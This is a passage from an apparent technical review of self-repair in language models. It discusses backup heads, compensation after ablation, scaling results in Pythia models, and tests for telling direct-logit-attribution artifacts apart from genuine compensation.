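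The size of this effect depends on what the researcher measures. Enlarging every logit by 2% adds 0.30 to a logit of 15 but 0.07 to a logit difference of 3.56, the average for GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John sentences. Measuring a single logit can therefore make ablation look much less harmful than it is, which supports Oskin's advice to measure the logit difference instead.

### Backup heads

In GPT-2 small, backup name mover heads can offset much of the effect of removing the name movers. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), Gong, Lu and colleagues removed the three name movers, and the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The combined direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers also held the backups at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response helps preserve the answer.

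Measurements on the intact model are poor at finding backup heads. The best method of this kind that Gong and colleagues tested, a gradient method, ranked a backup head above a randomly chosen other head 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They also prove that no such method can always succeed, because a completely dormant backup head can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as an irrelevant head.

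Comparing each head's ablation effect before and after removing the name movers raised the figure to 94%. Comparing each head's direct contribution before and after raised it to 97%, and this takes only one ablated run per prompt besides the original run. This test may unfairly favor the direct contribution, because Wang and colleagues originally identified the backups in a similar way.

Rushing and Nanda offer a possible explanation for backup heads. When they gave these heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads began to copy names too. Perhaps both kinds of head respond to the same signal, and the name movers reduce that signal once they have copied the name.

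#### Do backups switch on?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair usually comes from components that already counteract the ablated one in the intact model, rather than from components that start working when another fails, as the word "backup" suggests.

They studied four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that had to judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers changed the activations of these neurons in steps, from their value on the original statement to their value on a matching statement with the opposite answer. They then measured how much later components affected the verdict:

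E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the neurons' signal. It is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal favours neither answer, and −1 when the signal is reversed. "Own" is the part of a later component's effect that doesn't depend on the signal, and γ measures how that component responds to the signal.

Most responses were close to a straight line, whereas a component that switched on after a failure would stay at one level and then rise. Of the 81 later neurons and other single directions that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the researchers could test on the Mary-and-John sentences also had nearly straight-line responses, all with negative slopes.

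A steady linear response resembles McGrath and colleagues' erasure function more than their self-repair function. But a component with a negative slope can still raise the right answer's logit in the intact model. The backup name movers contribute 0.57 when the name movers are present and 1.68 when they are removed. A line with an own value of 1.68 and a slope of −1.11 would fit both numbers. The name movers would then always be reducing the backups' contribution, which would still be positive in the intact model.

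The study covered only components whose outputs promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood, and its main experiments used a single task. It is good evidence that some self-repair works this way, but it is too narrow to show that all self-repair does.

### Do larger models repair less?

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured the different kinds of repair together in six Pythia models. They used the Mary-and-John sentences and ablated heads that copy the right name, aiming to remove a similar amount of direct contribution from each model. They then divided the response into three parts:

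- suppression: two heads that normally lower the copied name's logit do so less;
- other components: the net change in the direct contributions of all the remaining heads and MLPs;
- normalisation: the effect of the new final scale.

Subtracting these three parts from the removed contribution gives the loss in the logit difference, apart from rounding.

| Model | Removed contribution | Suppression | Other components | Normalisation | Loss in logit difference |
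|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

In the three smaller models, ablating these helpful heads slightly increased the logit difference. In the three larger ones, it reduced the logit difference by more than half of the heads' direct contribution. The direct contributions therefore predicted the effect of ablation much better in the larger models.

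Normalisation accounted for 3% to 18% of the repair, depending on the model. Ahmad and colleagues attributed at most 4.5% to it in their experiments. Both studies measured differences between logits, which may partly explain why their figures are lower than Rushing and Nanda's 30%.

Later components in the largest model still responded to the ablation. When Gupta and colleagues held the most responsive heads and the two suppressing heads at their original outputs, the 12B model's loss rose from 0.58 to 1.02. That is more than the direct contribution they had removed. The small totals in the table may therefore hide larger changes that partly cancel.

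These results come from one task and one trained model of each size. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), larger models seem to compensate more. The study ablated the five heads in each model that most clearly perform induction, or continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. This removed up to 63.7% of the models' ability to benefit from repeated text, but only 4.7% in GPT-2 medium and 3.6% in GPT-2 large. Self-repair may not be the reason, because other heads may already do the same work in the intact model and could preserve most of the ability without changing their outputs.

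### Is a component with a backup important?

Suppose a head adds 2 to the right answer's logit, and a backup fully replaces that contribution after ablation. Rushing and Nanda ask whether such a head is irrelevant or important but compensated for, and leave the question open. McGrath and colleagues similarly ask whether the original layer or the circuit that takes over is responsible for the output. They suggest that theories of actual causation, which try to define what counts as a cause of a particular event, might help.

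The head can be called important because it produced the answer. Similarly, a lifeguard who rescues a swimmer still made the rescue, even if another lifeguard was ready to do it. An explanation of the intact model that left out the head would be wrong.

The argument against treating the head as important is that nothing depends on it. A researcher who relied on its high direct contribution and deleted it to remove a behaviour would fail.

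Gong and colleagues avoid choosing between these views by defining a component's importance relative to which other components are also removed. Removing a head or its backup alone can do little damage, even when removing both does a lot. In GPT-2 small, ablating the name movers and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. The gap was even larger in Ye's small sorting models. This definition fits the facts best, but a component's importance can then vary with the set chosen for removal, and there are far too many sets to test.

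Direct logit attribution and ablation disagree mostly because they answer different questions. A component's direct contribution helps explain how the intact model reached its answer, provided nothing later in the model erased it. Ablating a single component shows what happens without it, but only ablating several together can show whether the model depends on them as a group.

Rushing and Nanda think imperfect self-repair is often tolerable in circuit discovery, where a researcher only has to decide whether a component belongs in the circuit, not measure its exact effect. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they can lose much of their measured effect and still stand out. Researchers are more likely to miss borderline components and any component whose backup replaces it completely.

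### Tests that tell the cases apart

The table lists the main explanations, the misleading measurement in each case, and what to look for when recalculating direct contributions after ablation.

| Explanation | What misleads | Scores after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Constant output | The component's score, if read as a response to the prompt | Other scores may not change |
| Erasure | The component's score, if read without the eraser's | A later component's negative score moves towards zero |
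| Backup | Ablation of the component alone | A later component's low or positive score rises |
| Scale change | The change in a single logit | Other scores stay the same, but the logit falls by less than the removed score |

A researcher can test whether a component's output is constant by running the model on unrelated text, as Janiak and colleagues did, and scoring the component's output there with the original prompt's unembedding direction and frozen scale. If the score barely changes, the original score isn't evidence that the component helped work out this particular answer. If the score does change, a later component might still erase the output.

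Recalculating all the scores after ablation is the most informative test, because one extra run covers every later component. The scores should use the frozen scale from the original run, so that any change in the logit beyond the total change in the scores comes from the final normalisation. To check whether a later component's response helps preserve the answer, a researcher can repeat the ablation while holding that component's output at its original value. If the loss is larger than in the first ablation, the response was helping to preserve the answer.

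Path patching can test whether a suspected eraser responds directly to the component by blocking the path between them. When Gupta and colleagues did this in the Pythia models, the suppressing heads lowered the correct name's logit less when they could no longer read the name-copying heads' output. Blocking the path barely affected the backup heads, but completely ablating the name-copying heads did affect them. The backup heads seem to react to wider changes in the model, so a negative result doesn't rule out a backup.

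The easiest test is to vary the correct answer, since this requires no intervention. A fixed push towards "bottom" averages out over a balanced set of prompts, so the test exposes a constant output like L0H2's. It can't expose every case of erasure, though. If one head raises whichever name is correct and a later head cancels most of that increase, each head's contribution keeps the same sign on every prompt. Finding the connection between them then requires ablating a head or blocking a path.
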